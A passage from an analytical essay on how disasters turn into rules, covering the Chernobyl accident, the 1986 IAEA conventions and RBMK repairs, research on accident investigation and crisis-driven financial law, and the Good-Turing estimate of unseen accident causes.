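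Experts still disagree about whether the surge began with steam that formed as the pumps slowed or with the rods, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nikolai Steinberg, who chaired the Soviet commission, told the magazine that the operator pressed the button because the test was over, and that the surge came only afterwards. INSAG thought the rods were probably decisive but doubted that the answer mattered, since a failed pump or a burst channel could have caused almost the same accident. The technical cause was therefore two design faults combined with the unstable state the operators had left the reactor in.

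### Three precursors

A precursor is an earlier, smaller event that showed the same weakness as a later accident. Chernobyl had at least three.

In 1975 an accident at reactor number 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first RBMK, showed that a local rise in reactivity could damage the core. In 1982 fuel failed in reactor number 1 at Chernobyl. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that the control rods could add reactivity while being inserted.

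After Ignalina, the chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the problem. He promised to change the design but did not, and the plants never adopted his proposed limits on fully raising the rods. According to the IAEA, many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

Steinberg blames money. He said the Soviet Union wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas, and that its factories could easily make RBMK parts but not enough of the steel vessels needed for its other main reactor type. Whatever the reason, the designers knew about both faults at least two years before the accident, so preventing it did not require better foresight.

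### Nearly three days without a warning

The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*. Meanwhile, the wind carried radioactive material across Europe, and scientists eventually measured it over almost the whole northern hemisphere.

Days mattered in responding to the most urgent health risk, radioactive iodine. It falls on pasture, passes into milk and collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink the milk. A government that knows in time can keep contaminated milk off the market and hand out tablets of ordinary iodine. By the end of 1995, doctors had reported about 800 cases of thyroid cancer in children under 15 in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *One decade after Chernobyl* (1996).

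These children lived in the former Soviet Union and needed their own authorities to act, so a faster message to foreign governments would not have protected them directly. Doses abroad were much lower, but governments there had to make decisions without the facts. In the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Dutch minister recalled that his country had introduced health measures within days of the accident, when nobody knew how much radioactivity had escaped or how much more was coming.

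Deputy Premier Boris Shcherbina, who had led a Soviet inquiry into the accident, said that officials had not understood its scale or realised that contamination would cross the border. His account was convenient for his government, but nobody can rule it out. It also mattered for the wording of the convention.

### Four months of negotiation

The idea of a treaty predated Chernobyl. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, recommended one convention on prompt notification and another on mutual assistance. Fischer records that the agency's Board of Governors rejected both and decided that guidelines would be enough. In 1984 the IAEA published guidelines on reporting accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped draft but did not follow in April 1986.

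Government experts met on 21 July 1986 and had drafts of both conventions by 15 August, ten days before the start of the review meeting at which Soviet scientists first explained the causes of the accident to foreign experts. The drafters therefore could not have known much about the role of the control rods or the steam. They based the notification convention on the 1984 guidelines, which fits Romano's observation about financial laws that people in a hurry turn to solutions that already exist.

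The experts disagreed most about which accidents a state would have to report. Under their draft, the duty applied only if radioactive material might cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance" for another state. Italy refused to join the experts' consensus. Its delegate complained that the wording was vague and left the decision to the country where the accident had happened. Italy wanted states to be required to report, without further assessment, any significant release that caused an emergency outside the plant. The Netherlands proposed that states voluntarily report every accident that led to off-site emergency measures. Switzerland asked for a numerical definition of radiological significance.

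Countries also disagreed about nuclear weapons. Argentina, Iran and five other countries, including France, proposed wording that would have covered accidents with weapons and weapons tests. According to Iran's delegate, only the United States and the Soviet Union opposed it, and the Soviet Union later changed its position. The five nuclear powers instead promised to report such accidents voluntarily.

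A special session of the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna adopted both texts on 26 September without a vote. It referred the proposals for a stronger notification convention, including the Dutch one, to the Board of Governors for later discussion. Hans Blix, Eklund's successor, told reporters that the result was "the common denominator that was achievable today".

Governments took the same approach to reactor safety. In the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), which the session received for consideration, they reaffirmed that each country with nuclear activities "is itself responsible" for their safety.

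Several delegates thought the two 1986 conventions neglected the more important task of preventing accidents. In the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Danish delegate argued that agreeing to notify and help each other after an accident was not enough, and that countries had to make the plants safe. Norway's delegate considered better safety standards more important than the two agreements. Italy wanted to prioritize common rules for design, construction and operation. Governments therefore knew when they adopted the conventions that they did not set safety standards for plants.

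### What states agreed to do

The main articles of the IAEA's notification convention are short:

| Article | What states agreed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To cover accidents at any reactor, fuel plant or waste site, in transport, and with radioactive sources, including those in spacecraft | Only if a release may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety |
| 2 | To tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected "forthwith" what happened, when and where | No deadline in hours |
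| 3 | That they may report other accidents too | Voluntary |
| 5 | To supply the cause, the likely course of the accident, the make-up of the release, weather data, measurements and protective measures | Only what they know at the time; they may ask for confidentiality |
| 7 | To name a contact point that is always available | None |
| 11 | To take unresolved disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice | A state may opt out when it joins |

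The IAEA passes each notification on to other governments. If a country has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear country that has not joined the convention, it can also ask the agency to study how that country without nuclear activities could set up radiation monitoring. The convention sets no penalty for a late warning. It covers only warnings to other governments and the IAEA, so it would not have required the Soviet authorities to tell their own population anything.

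The assistance convention sets out how countries ask for help and how that help is managed when it arrives. The Los Angeles Times reported that people who come to help receive immunity from arrest, legal proceedings and taxation. The country that asked for help must return borrowed equipment where possible and pay promptly for anything that was not a gift. Ireland's delegate complained that the text avoided the question of liability for damage, and Norway's delegate complained that neither convention dealt with preparing for accidents.

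Whether the notification convention would have produced an earlier warning in April 1986 depends on whether Shcherbina's explanation was true. If Soviet officials knew that the cloud would cross the border and kept quiet, they would have been breaking a treaty instead of ignoring a guideline, a difference Blix stressed when reporters asked him. But if they really did not expect the release to reach other countries, they would have had no duty to report until they did. The Italian proposal would have required them to report as soon as a significant release caused an emergency outside the plant, which means by 27 April, when the evacuation of nearby residents began.

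Even so, the convention quickly addressed a real failure. It came into force on 27 October 1986, thirty days after Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had agreed to be bound by it, and now has 136 parties, including four international organisations. It covers any type of reactor, not just the RBMK, and any cause of accident, but like the duty to telephone the waterworks, it does not prevent accidents.

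### The experts change their diagnosis

At the review meeting in August 1986, the Soviet delegation blamed the accident on an improbable coincidence of rule-breaking by the operators and did not mention the fault in the rods. INSAG found this explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives. Its first report, INSAG-1, appeared in September and emphasized the operators' violations, but it also named the reactor's positive feedback as the primary cause of the surge and recommended that plants should withstand operators' mistakes as far as possible.

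Using the effect of steam alone, some Western analysts could not reproduce the surge that the Soviet scientists had described, so they looked for another source of reactivity and inferred that inserting the control rods had added some. Soviet experts acknowledged this effect at a conference in 1987.

In 1990 the Soviet nuclear regulator appointed a commission led by Steinberg. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the institutes responsible for the RBMK refused to give him the control room records. He worked instead from papers in the criminal case, which the Supreme Court kept in a separate room because they were radioactive. The commission compared the reactor with the safety rules in force when it was designed and found that it broke several.

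INSAG used this work in INSAG-7 and withdrew several of its accusations against the operators. INSAG-1, the 1986 report, had said that running the reactor below 700 megawatts was forbidden, but no such rule had existed. The chief engineer had authorised the staff to switch off the emergency cooling, as the plant's procedures allowed, and INSAG did not think that this affected the accident. The operators had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down automatically when the turbine stopped. INSAG-1 had stated that this signal would have saved the reactor, but INSAG now thought that an automatic shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, because it would have inserted the same rods.

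INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group, shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design. But the operators had left too few control rods in the core, and INSAG still considered their decision to change the test on the spot a serious error.

Steinberg had been chief engineer at Chernobyl, so he is not a neutral witness. But INSAG also printed a separate report signed by the institutes that designed the RBMK, and Steinberg says its conclusions are essentially the same as his.

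This revision has little bearing on the conventions, because states need to warn of a release whatever caused it. It also did not delay the first repairs. According to Steinberg, one of the responsible institutes examined 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and accepted only one, the combination of the rods and the steam. The first programme of improvements started in the same months, so the people repairing the reactors had a better diagnosis than the one their government gave to the world.

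The mistake may have harmed other countries more. The Los Angeles Times article *Another Chernobyl 'Not Possible,' Soviets Assert* reports that at the end of the August meeting, the head of the Soviet delegation said a similar accident was impossible anywhere in the world, and Western experts said their own systems were superior in crucial ways. An account that blamed reckless operators and an unusual reactor gave those experts little reason to ask whether their own designers and regulators might also fail to act on a known defect.

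### Repairs to the reactors

The most direct response to the technical cause was a set of changes to every remaining RBMK. INSAG listed them in 1992, mostly on the word of the Soviet authorities:

| | In April 1986 | After the first repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fixed absorbers | Plants removed most of them as the fuel burned | 80 to 90 per reactor |
| Minimum number of rods, or their equivalent, in the core | 15 | 43 to 48 |
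| Water below the graphite of a raised rod | 1.25 metres | New rods leave no water column |
| Time to insert the rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 extra rods, which act within 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady running | No limit | 700 megawatts of heat |
| Switching off emergency protection | Staff could do it with a piece of wire | Not allowed at power; the switch needs two keys |

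Plants also changed to fuel with 2.4% uranium-235, the type that splits most easily, to make up for the neutrons lost to the new absorbers. The engineers designed the fast system to remove reactivity equal to at least twice the delayed fraction, which they calculated would offset a complete loss of water. Before the accident, losing the water could have added four to five times the delayed fraction, so the changes must have reduced the effect of steam by more than half. INSAG warned that plants would lose this benefit if they used the richer fuel to keep each load in the reactor longer.

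The repairs addressed both main faults and several lesser ones, and were closely tied to this accident. The new minimum power, for example, was exactly the level at which the test should have taken place. Such backward-looking engineering was the right place to start for reactors with the same defects.

Independent evidence came later, from a forum that the IAEA held in Vienna in April 1996 and that Lederman summarised in *Nuclear Safety Aspects*. Its participants had no doubt that the changes made from 1987 to 1991 had significantly reduced the faults behind the accident. The IAEA concluded that the 15 similar reactors still running in Lithuania, Russia and Ukraine were safe enough to "practically prevent" the same type of accident. Rémy Carle, chairman of the operators' association, made a similarly limited claim in The Independent, that the accident "as it happened in 1986, cannot happen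 again".

Both statements concern a repeat of one sequence of events. A second stage of work, meant to address other weaknesses, was running late. On the oldest RBMKs, these weaknesses included the emergency cooling and the partial enclosures meant to hold in radioactive material. Lederman called the shortage of money possibly the main problem for RBMK safety. The Independent estimated that bringing an RBMK up to Western standards would cost $100 million to $150 million. For 15 reactors, that is $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion.

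Foreign help was substantial but fell well short of this. In 1991 eight Western countries and the three countries with RBMK reactors formed a consortium under the European Commission, and the consortium made more than 300 recommendations. By the end of 1995 the European Union and 14 countries had pledged 245 million ECU, the unit that preceded the euro, to a safety fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The fund paid for items such as inspection equipment, fire protection and a training simulator. The G7 industrial countries promised $2.3 billion in aid and credits to close Chernobyl altogether, but in 1996 RFE/RL reported Ukrainian complaints that none of it had arrived.

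Operators and the IAEA also did more to check how plants were run. The agency planned to increase its voluntary inspections of operating procedures from three a year to about 12 in 1987 and 20 in 1988. Plant operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another's plants. In 1992 a group of users of Soviet-built reactors drew up a common list of improvements for the RBMK. Such reviews can find problems before they cause an accident, but the reviewers cannot force an operator to fix them or pay for the work.

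### The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety

Detailed IAEA safety codes for power plants had existed since the 1970s. In 1974 the agency's board decided that these would be recommendations, and in the 1980s it again decided against making them binding. After Chernobyl, the Netherlands and others asked for stricter obligations, and Blix said the agency would consider compulsory minimum standards.

Drafting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety began only in 1992, and governments adopted it in 1994. It requires its parties to submit regular reports on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants for review by the other parties. The drafters left out any reference to the IAEA's codes. Fischer explains that they feared "petrification", in which a treaty would fix technical standards that were likely to change many times.

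That fear was sensible, though critics of rules written after disasters usually complain of the opposite. Rules about graphite and rod speeds would have been obsolete once engineers had repaired the RBMKs. The drafters avoided tying the treaty to Chernobyl by leaving the details to the codes, but they also gave up a precise standard that countries could use to hold each other to account.

### Did one country's fault need a world treaty?

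Defenders of the 1986 conventions can argue that the omission was deliberate and correct. Only the Soviet Union operated RBMKs in 1986, so a treaty article about their control rods would have bound a single government, which had already started the repairs. Belgium's delegate told the special session that his country's reactors were too different for it to draw any technical conclusions yet. A warning, by contrast, requires an agreement between the country that sends it and the countries that receive it.

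The timing also supports this argument. If the drafters had tried to address the cause in the summer of 1986, they would have worked from the account that blamed the operators. Their treaty might well have contained rules on staff discipline but none on the control rods.

The defence is weaker when applied to the reasons the fault lasted so long. Only the RBMK had these rods, but any country can have a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production, or designers who learn of a defect and leave it in place. INSAG-7 names both among the causes. Soviet regulations of 1974 already required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get approval for it, but the designers of Chernobyl's reactor number 4 listed none. Another design standard from the IAEA would probably have been ignored too, unless someone outside the Soviet nuclear industry could check the plant.

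The notification convention would not have required the Soviet Union to disclose the fault either, had it been in force when the fault was discovered at Ignalina in 1983. The discovery involved no release of radioactivity, let alone one that might cross a border.

Wider rules had been proposed by 1986. The IAEA already ran a voluntary system for reporting incidents at power plants, and Sweden's delegate asked that every member state participate effectively. Before the accident, Ireland had proposed an international safety inspectorate, which would have had checking national regulators as one of its main tasks. Either measure would have given foreign experts some chance to learn of a case like Ignalina, although a government determined to hide a defect could have withheld reports or refused access. Governments would have found it much harder to agree on inspection than on notification. After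 Three Mile Island, France, West Germany, Canada and Britain had all insisted that national authorities bore the ultimate responsibility for nuclear safety.

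## How an accident is turned into a rule

Neither the Concordat nor the Chernobyl conventions dealt with the technical cause of the disaster that prompted them. A cause can be left out during the investigation, when officials choose which problem to solve, when governments bargain, or when lawyers write the text. Much of the research on the politics of these steps concerns American financial law.

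### Diagnosis

Investigators use wreckage, records and witnesses to compile a list of causes, and their method partly determines what they list. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Every manual contains a model of how accidents happen, and investigators tend to find the causes that the model includes. At the dye works, an investigator who looks for broken parts will report the valve. One who asks what each person needed to know will report that nobody had told the night manager to ring the waterworks. Both reports would be accurate, but they would lead to different rules.

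The same three researchers later interviewed 22 Swedish investigators for *What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix* (2010). Many investigations stopped at causes that already had a practical remedy. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent a repeat soon, but the people who write rules may never hear about a cause that has no ready remedy. Settlement risk was in roughly that position in 1975.

Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgment in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had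 won, put a Gurkha victory at about 38%, compared with 21% among readers who did not know the result. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still favoured the one he had given them.

Hindsight can narrow a rule as well as make the people who missed the danger look careless. The four probabilities that Fischhoff's readers assigned had to add up to 100%, so when they rated the reported outcome as more likely, they had to rate the others as less likely. If accident investigators think the same way, the corroded valve will seem more dangerous to them than it did before the accident, and the hose and the overfilled tank will seem less dangerous. However, Fischhoff's readers were judging a distant war from a short text, and professional investigators have much more evidence. Some accidents were also foreseeable, as Chernobyl was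 to the reactor's designers. Documents written before the accident are the best protection against hindsight, because the people who wrote them did not know what would happen.

Pressure to name a culprit narrows the diagnosis further. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) compares five disasters and notes that politicians and the public usually call for people to be dismissed or punished. Individuals were often the immediate cause, but their organisations had pushed them towards the mistake. At the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where an explosion killed 29 people in 2010, the workforce knew that production took priority over safety.

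Even a thorough inquiry can leave part of an accident unexplained. In 2005 petrol leaked from an overfilled tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded with far more force than experts expected. Black reports that when the investigators finished, they could explain the leak but not why the explosion had been so strong. The people who wrote rules afterwards could deal confidently with overfilling, but they had to guess how far houses should be from a depot.

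### Choice of problem

Officials cannot legislate about every cause on the list, and most of the time they legislate about none. The legal historian Stuart Banner studied 300 years of securities law to find out what produces new rules. His answer was "In a nutshell, crashes," as quoted in Kaal's *Dynamic Regulation of the Financial Services Industry*.

Political scientists call such occasions focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland describes them as sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and says that the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events affected policy more where an organised group of experts and advocates was ready to use them, as with earthquakes, than where there was no such group, as with hurricanes. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a deadlock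 of more than a decade in Congress over who should pay for spills. Officials may therefore choose a problem that somebody was already working on, whether or not it was the main cause of the accident.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how public concern about a danger can grow so quickly. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. A vivid event gives everyone an example, and talking about it makes it even easier to recall. Some people also keep their doubts to themselves for fear of seeming callous. Activists and companies can start this process deliberately. One of the paper's main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. Kuran and Sunstein argue that public alarm there went well beyond what the medical evidence supported and helped to produce a costly national clean-up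 law.

A cascade can explain why governments act, but it explains little about which part of an accident they act on. Bankers and officials remembered Herstatt vividly, yet settlement risk was hard to explain to anyone but specialists, and central banks went two decades without a strategy for it.

Officials also have their own reputations to protect. In an interview with the University of Virginia about his book *Wasting a Crisis* (2015), Paul Mahoney, then dean of its law school, said that politicians and regulators explaining a crisis ignore any policies that people could associate with them, and say instead that bad actors did bad things because there were too few rules. Mahoney calls this the "market-failure narrative" and has found examples from the late 17th century onwards. His own account of the 2008 financial crisis begins with American regulators, who from the 1980s led lenders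 to expect that the government would rescue any large bank, so lenders stopped watching the banks closely. When the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, lenders no longer knew whom it would rescue and withdrew from everyone.

Mahoney criticizes financial regulation, so this explanation suits his position, just as the other one suits regulators. But the same behaviour also occurs outside finance. The first Soviet account of Chernobyl, for example, did not blame the reactor's designers.

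The American response to the 2008 financial crisis is a well-supported case of lawmakers leaving a cause alone. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that back home loans, both needed very large public rescues. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, the Yale law professor Romano calls them the crisis's "ground zero" and complains that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 reform law, does not even attempt to deal with them. John Coffee of Columbia University, her main opponent in the debate over such laws, agrees in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) that the two companies escaped despite very culpable behaviour. He says this happened because a large majority in Congress wanted mortgages to remain easy to get.

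### Agreement

Once officials have chosen a problem, they need enough support for a solution. An agreement between states usually needs the support of nearly all of them, and a government will resist any text that lets outsiders judge its own supervisors or power plants. Governments give up little authority when they accept a duty to warn or to share information, and the duties they accepted in Vienna and Basel were about as limited.

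Governments also protect their own industries. Romano gives an example from the Basel Committee's later agreements on capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses. The first of these agreements followed the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s. In deciding what counted as capital of the best quality, Japanese negotiators wanted to include expected tax reductions, the Americans wanted the right to collect fees for administering mortgages, and the French and Germans wanted minority stakes in other financial firms. The agreement included all three. In 2010, after a much larger crisis, the committee kept the three items and limited each to the same 10%. Romano finds no economic reason to count them as capital or to treat them alike, so the identical limit looks much more like a bargain than an estimate of risk.

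Domestic bargaining can block a broad rule just as effectively. Before 2010 the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore drilling regulator, tried more than once to require oil companies to produce a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Black, the industry, Congress and the White House budget office blocked these reforms every time. The agency also collected the government's royalties from drilling, and some of its staff earned more if they issued licences faster. In 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people. Coffee's argument that reform needs a disaster rests on cases like this, in which an agency proposed a broader rule in calm conditions and was blocked.

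### Drafting

Drafters turn the bargain into rules that an inspector can apply. When they are in a hurry, they favour measures that are easy to name and check. Legislators can explain a new committee or a numerical limit to voters, and a regulator can quickly see whether a firm has complied. It is much harder to judge whether a company's engineers would dare to stop production.

Borrowing an existing rule is faster still. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting scandals at several large American companies. One of its most expensive provisions requires auditors to vouch for a company's internal controls, the checks meant to keep its accounts accurate. Romano found that Congress had taken this provision from a 1991 law on banks, and that nobody had analysed whether it would suit public companies of every size. It proved too expensive for small ones. However, *The Contingent Origins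 of Financial Legislation* (2021), a study of seven major American laws passed between 1913 and 2020, found that people with a ready-made proposal rarely got it through Congress without substantial changes. Both findings can be right, since a borrowed clause may survive intact in a law that Congress has otherwise rewritten.

A numerical threshold is also quick to write. Dodd-Frank placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. Coffee, who supports the law, thinks that figure was probably too low. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, which he thinks may be too high. A bank's size is easy to verify but is only a rough guide to how much damage its failure would do.

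When drafters cannot settle the details of a law in time, they leave them to regulators. By Romano's count, Dodd-Frank required regulators to write 400 rules and carry out 87 studies, and they had missed 104 deadlines within a year. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* counts 243 rulemakings and 67 studies. The total depends on the method, but on either count regulators had little time for each. In principle, delegation lets experts learn more before they decide. Romano suspects that legislators also delegate so that they can claim credit if the rules succeed and blame the agency if they fail.

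She also describes a provision that created a new danger. To make derivatives trading safer, Congress required traders to put many of these contracts through a central clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller. The way the clearing system handled customers' collateral exposed pension funds and asset managers to more risk than before, but nobody noticed until regulators tried to put the provision into practice. Changing the arrangements to protect these investors was expensive.

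Easily checked safety measures, such as handrails, can draw attention away from the main hazard even when each is useful. The Buncefield inquiry, which Black quotes, warned that companies and regulators can neglect major hazards because ordinary workplace safety is less demanding.

Detailed rules preserve what people learned from earlier deaths, an advantage their critics often overlook. New Zealand replaced its special rules for mines with general goals. The Pike River inquiry said that the old safeguards were "based on many years of hard-won experience from past tragedies", and that without them, mine operators and inspectors were left in limbo. In Black's view, the country had copied the British goal-setting system without enough of its supporting guidance. New Zealand had also cut its mines inspectorate to two people, so it is hard to say how much the missing rules mattered. The opposite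 problem arose in the Gulf of Mexico, where the American rules were highly prescriptive but too old to cover the industry's newer deep-water techniques.

### Romano and Coffee on timing

If so much is missed in the rush after a disaster, governments might do better to wait. Romano and Coffee have argued about this for years.

Romano argues that legislators pass crisis laws when they know least, because voters and journalists punish them for doing nothing, and then find those laws very hard to change. A repeal must pass through the same committees, votes and possible vetoes as a new law, and by then Congress has turned to other matters. Congress took 66 years to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Large firms may also come to like the rules. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*,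 quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, as saying that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business". Romano and Mahoney both want crisis laws to expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, replies that without crises there would be hardly any reform. He builds on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with much at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Banks therefore usually defeat investors and the general public. A crash gives politicians a reason to organise the losing side, which can then win for a short time. When public anger fades, the banks lobby regulators and Congress again and gradually weaken the law. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes, but thinks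 that this weakening soon removes them, along with much that was worth keeping. If the law had an expiry date, Congress would vote on renewing it just when the banks were strongest.

By 2018 Coffee had plenty of evidence that Dodd-Frank was wearing down. Regulators had drafted elaborate rules on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them. They had also relaxed the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account, and weakened the new consumer protection bureau. The laws of the 1930s, by contrast, had survived largely unchanged for about half a century. Coffee suggests that Dodd-Frank wore down faster because its purpose was abstract. Nobody would dare to propose abolishing the rules on investment funds after a fraud as vivid as Bernard Madoff's, but few voters have an opinion on the exact definition of a systemically important bank. He also notes that Europe reformed more slowly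 after 2008 and has reversed much less, perhaps because no single election can change control of the European Union. International safety rules might also be slow to agree and slow to undo, though one comparison between two political systems is thin evidence for that.

Romano answers that Coffee has the politics wrong. Trade unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies are also organised and well funded, and businesses often disagree with one another. She also calls him inconsistent for expecting the same agencies to correct a law's mistakes and to gut its useful parts. Coffee sees in Sarbanes-Oxley a costly provision that regulators and Congress quickly cut back, but Romano points out that the smallest companies waited eight years for their exemption and needed an act of Congress to get it. Mahoney's research also weakens Coffee's account. He concludes that the largest investment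 banks gained from the Securities Act of 1933 because it hampered newer competitors. If he is right, the public did not win a clear victory even at the start.

Both sides assume that major financial laws follow crises, as Ohlrogge (2022) observes of the wider debate in *Financial Crises and Legislation*. Romano tested this premise on 25 American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010, counting a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three financial crises or in the two years afterwards. Ten laws met this test. Those periods cover 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed 40% of the laws in a quarter of the years, a difference that she found was unlikely to be chance. The crisis laws also contained more regulation and led to more of it, although one of the three crises had much less effect than the others. Still, 15 of the 25 laws came in calmer times. *The Contingent Origins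 of Financial Legislation* also attributes major laws to close elections, a bank merger and a pandemic, and rejects the idea that such laws are generally hasty. Romano's test does not measure the quality of the laws, and she writes that more regulation, or more complicated regulation, is not necessarily bad policy.

Romano's own account of the Basel Committee's work suggests that haste explains only part of the trouble. Experts negotiated the committee's second agreement on capital from 1998 to 2004, with little attention from journalists and no crisis in the members' own banks to prompt it. Yet she argues that the Basel agreements made the 2008 crisis worse by letting banks hold less capital against mortgages, which encouraged banks worldwide to buy the same assets. She attributes the failure to political bargaining and to a financial system that changes faster than anyone can predict, neither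 of which more time would have fixed.

Coffee's view that reform would not pass without a crisis is more convincing than Romano's, and the blocked proposals for offshore drilling support it outside finance. Romano has better evidence that lawmakers act before they understand what happened. Neither gives much reason to expect later revisions to broaden a narrow rule. Companies that find a rule expensive can lobby against it, but the people whom the next kind of failure will harm can't lobby for a broader one, because they don't yet know who they are. Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk "a political orphan", and the same is true of preventing any danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

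### What recurs from one disaster to another

The critics' complaint would be much weaker if disasters were more alike than their surface details suggest. Sparrow thought that in a well-regulated industry every catastrophe is new. Black's comparison suggests otherwise. Besides Pike River, Buncefield and Macondo, she studied the Royal Bank of Scotland, which the British government rescued in 2008 at a cost of £46 billion, and New Zealand's "leaky buildings", where poor construction in the 1990s and early 2000s cost homeowners up to NZ$11.3 billion by one estimate. An independent inquiry had examined each of them.

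She found six kinds of contributory cause across the five: the incentives on individuals and groups, how organisations worked and dealt with one another, weak or contradictory methods of regulation, misunderstandings of the problem, poor communication, and misplaced trust or weak accountability. Britain's financial regulator and the regulators at Buncefield both dealt with immediate problems and neglected an event that seemed remote. The financial regulator's board spent its time on complaints about the mis-selling of financial products and very little on whether banks could survive heavy losses. At Buncefield, the regulators concentrated on known defects and did not review the site's safeguards as a whole. Agencies also failed to talk to each other. At Pike River, each agency read its duties narrowly and kept its information to itself, and at Buncefield two regulators had a written agreement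 to cooperate but mostly just copied each other into messages.

Black's cases, like the twelve disasters that Engineering X compared, cannot show how often the same weaknesses exist without a disaster. Her headings are also so broad that almost any accident would fit under one of them. Her cases differ, however, in which safeguard would have prevented each disaster. Before Macondo, one agency in the United States licensed drilling, collected the royalties and enforced safety, and it put revenue first. Separating licensing from safety is an obvious remedy, but in New Zealand the officials who issued mining licences had no duty to consider safety, and they licensed Pike River without examining the mine's safety. A government that applied the lesson of Macondo too literally could end up with the arrangement that failed at Pike River.

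## How much one accident tells about the next

People who write a rule after a single disaster assume that what went wrong once can help them predict what will go wrong next. They are relying on a sample of one, and simple arithmetic shows how little can be inferred from that. Researchers have also used the records of airlines, coal mines and nuclear plants to find out what organisations learn from their accidents in practice.

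### Getting more out of a few events

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe how organisations learn when they have very little history. They can study their few events in more depth, and they can also learn from near misses and from imagined histories of how events might have gone. The owner of the dye works could ask why nobody had the waterworks' telephone number, collect reports of every dripping hose, and work out what the same leak would have done during a flood.

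Near misses are far more common than accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) note in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* that French nuclear operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for safety. The researchers want a complete record of small and large events so that analysts can measure how often small ones grow into large ones. Without that rate, a near miss is hard to interpret. If a worker notices a nearly overflowing tank and stops the pump, the owner may conclude either that tanks are dangerous or that the workers are good at catching problems.

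Near misses also give a skewed sample, since hoses usually drip before they burst but lightning gives no warning. Imagined accidents can include lightning strikes, but nobody can imagine every accident. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, point out that airlines simulate many possible accidents but can't simulate every combination of events that could cause one, because there are far too many.

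### The chance of a new kind

In 1953 the British statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how likely the next event is to be of a kind that nobody has seen. He credited the idea to Alan Turing, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds that have occurred exactly once ÷ total number of events

In an invented example, a country's dye works have 20 spills in ten years. Corroded valves cause six, burst hoses four, overfilled tanks three and worn pump seals two. The other five causes occur once each: a cracked weld, a frozen pipe, a flood, a lightning strike and a worker who empties a mislabelled drum into the drain. The estimated chance that the next spill will have a new cause is therefore 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25.

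This works because each of the 20 spills can be treated as if it had not happened yet and compared with the other 19. For 15 of them, the other 19 include a spill of the same kind. The remaining five would each have been a surprise. If the next spill comes from the same mixture of causes, it should be a surprise about a quarter of the time.

After a single accident, the estimate is 1 ÷ 1, or 1, even in an industry where every accident has the same cause. It is that high because there is so little data. A second accident hardly helps, because the estimate drops to 0 if the two are of the same kind and stays at 1 if they are not. Predicting from one disaster that the next will be different therefore requires other evidence.

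Even with 20 spills, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data. If two of the six valve failures had instead been a second flood and a second lightning strike, the estimate would be 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15.

The estimate assumes that each kind of spill stays as likely as it was. Safety rules are meant to change how likely spills are, and new technology changes it too. The estimate also assumes that people define the kinds of spill before they start counting.

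### How the grouping changes the answer

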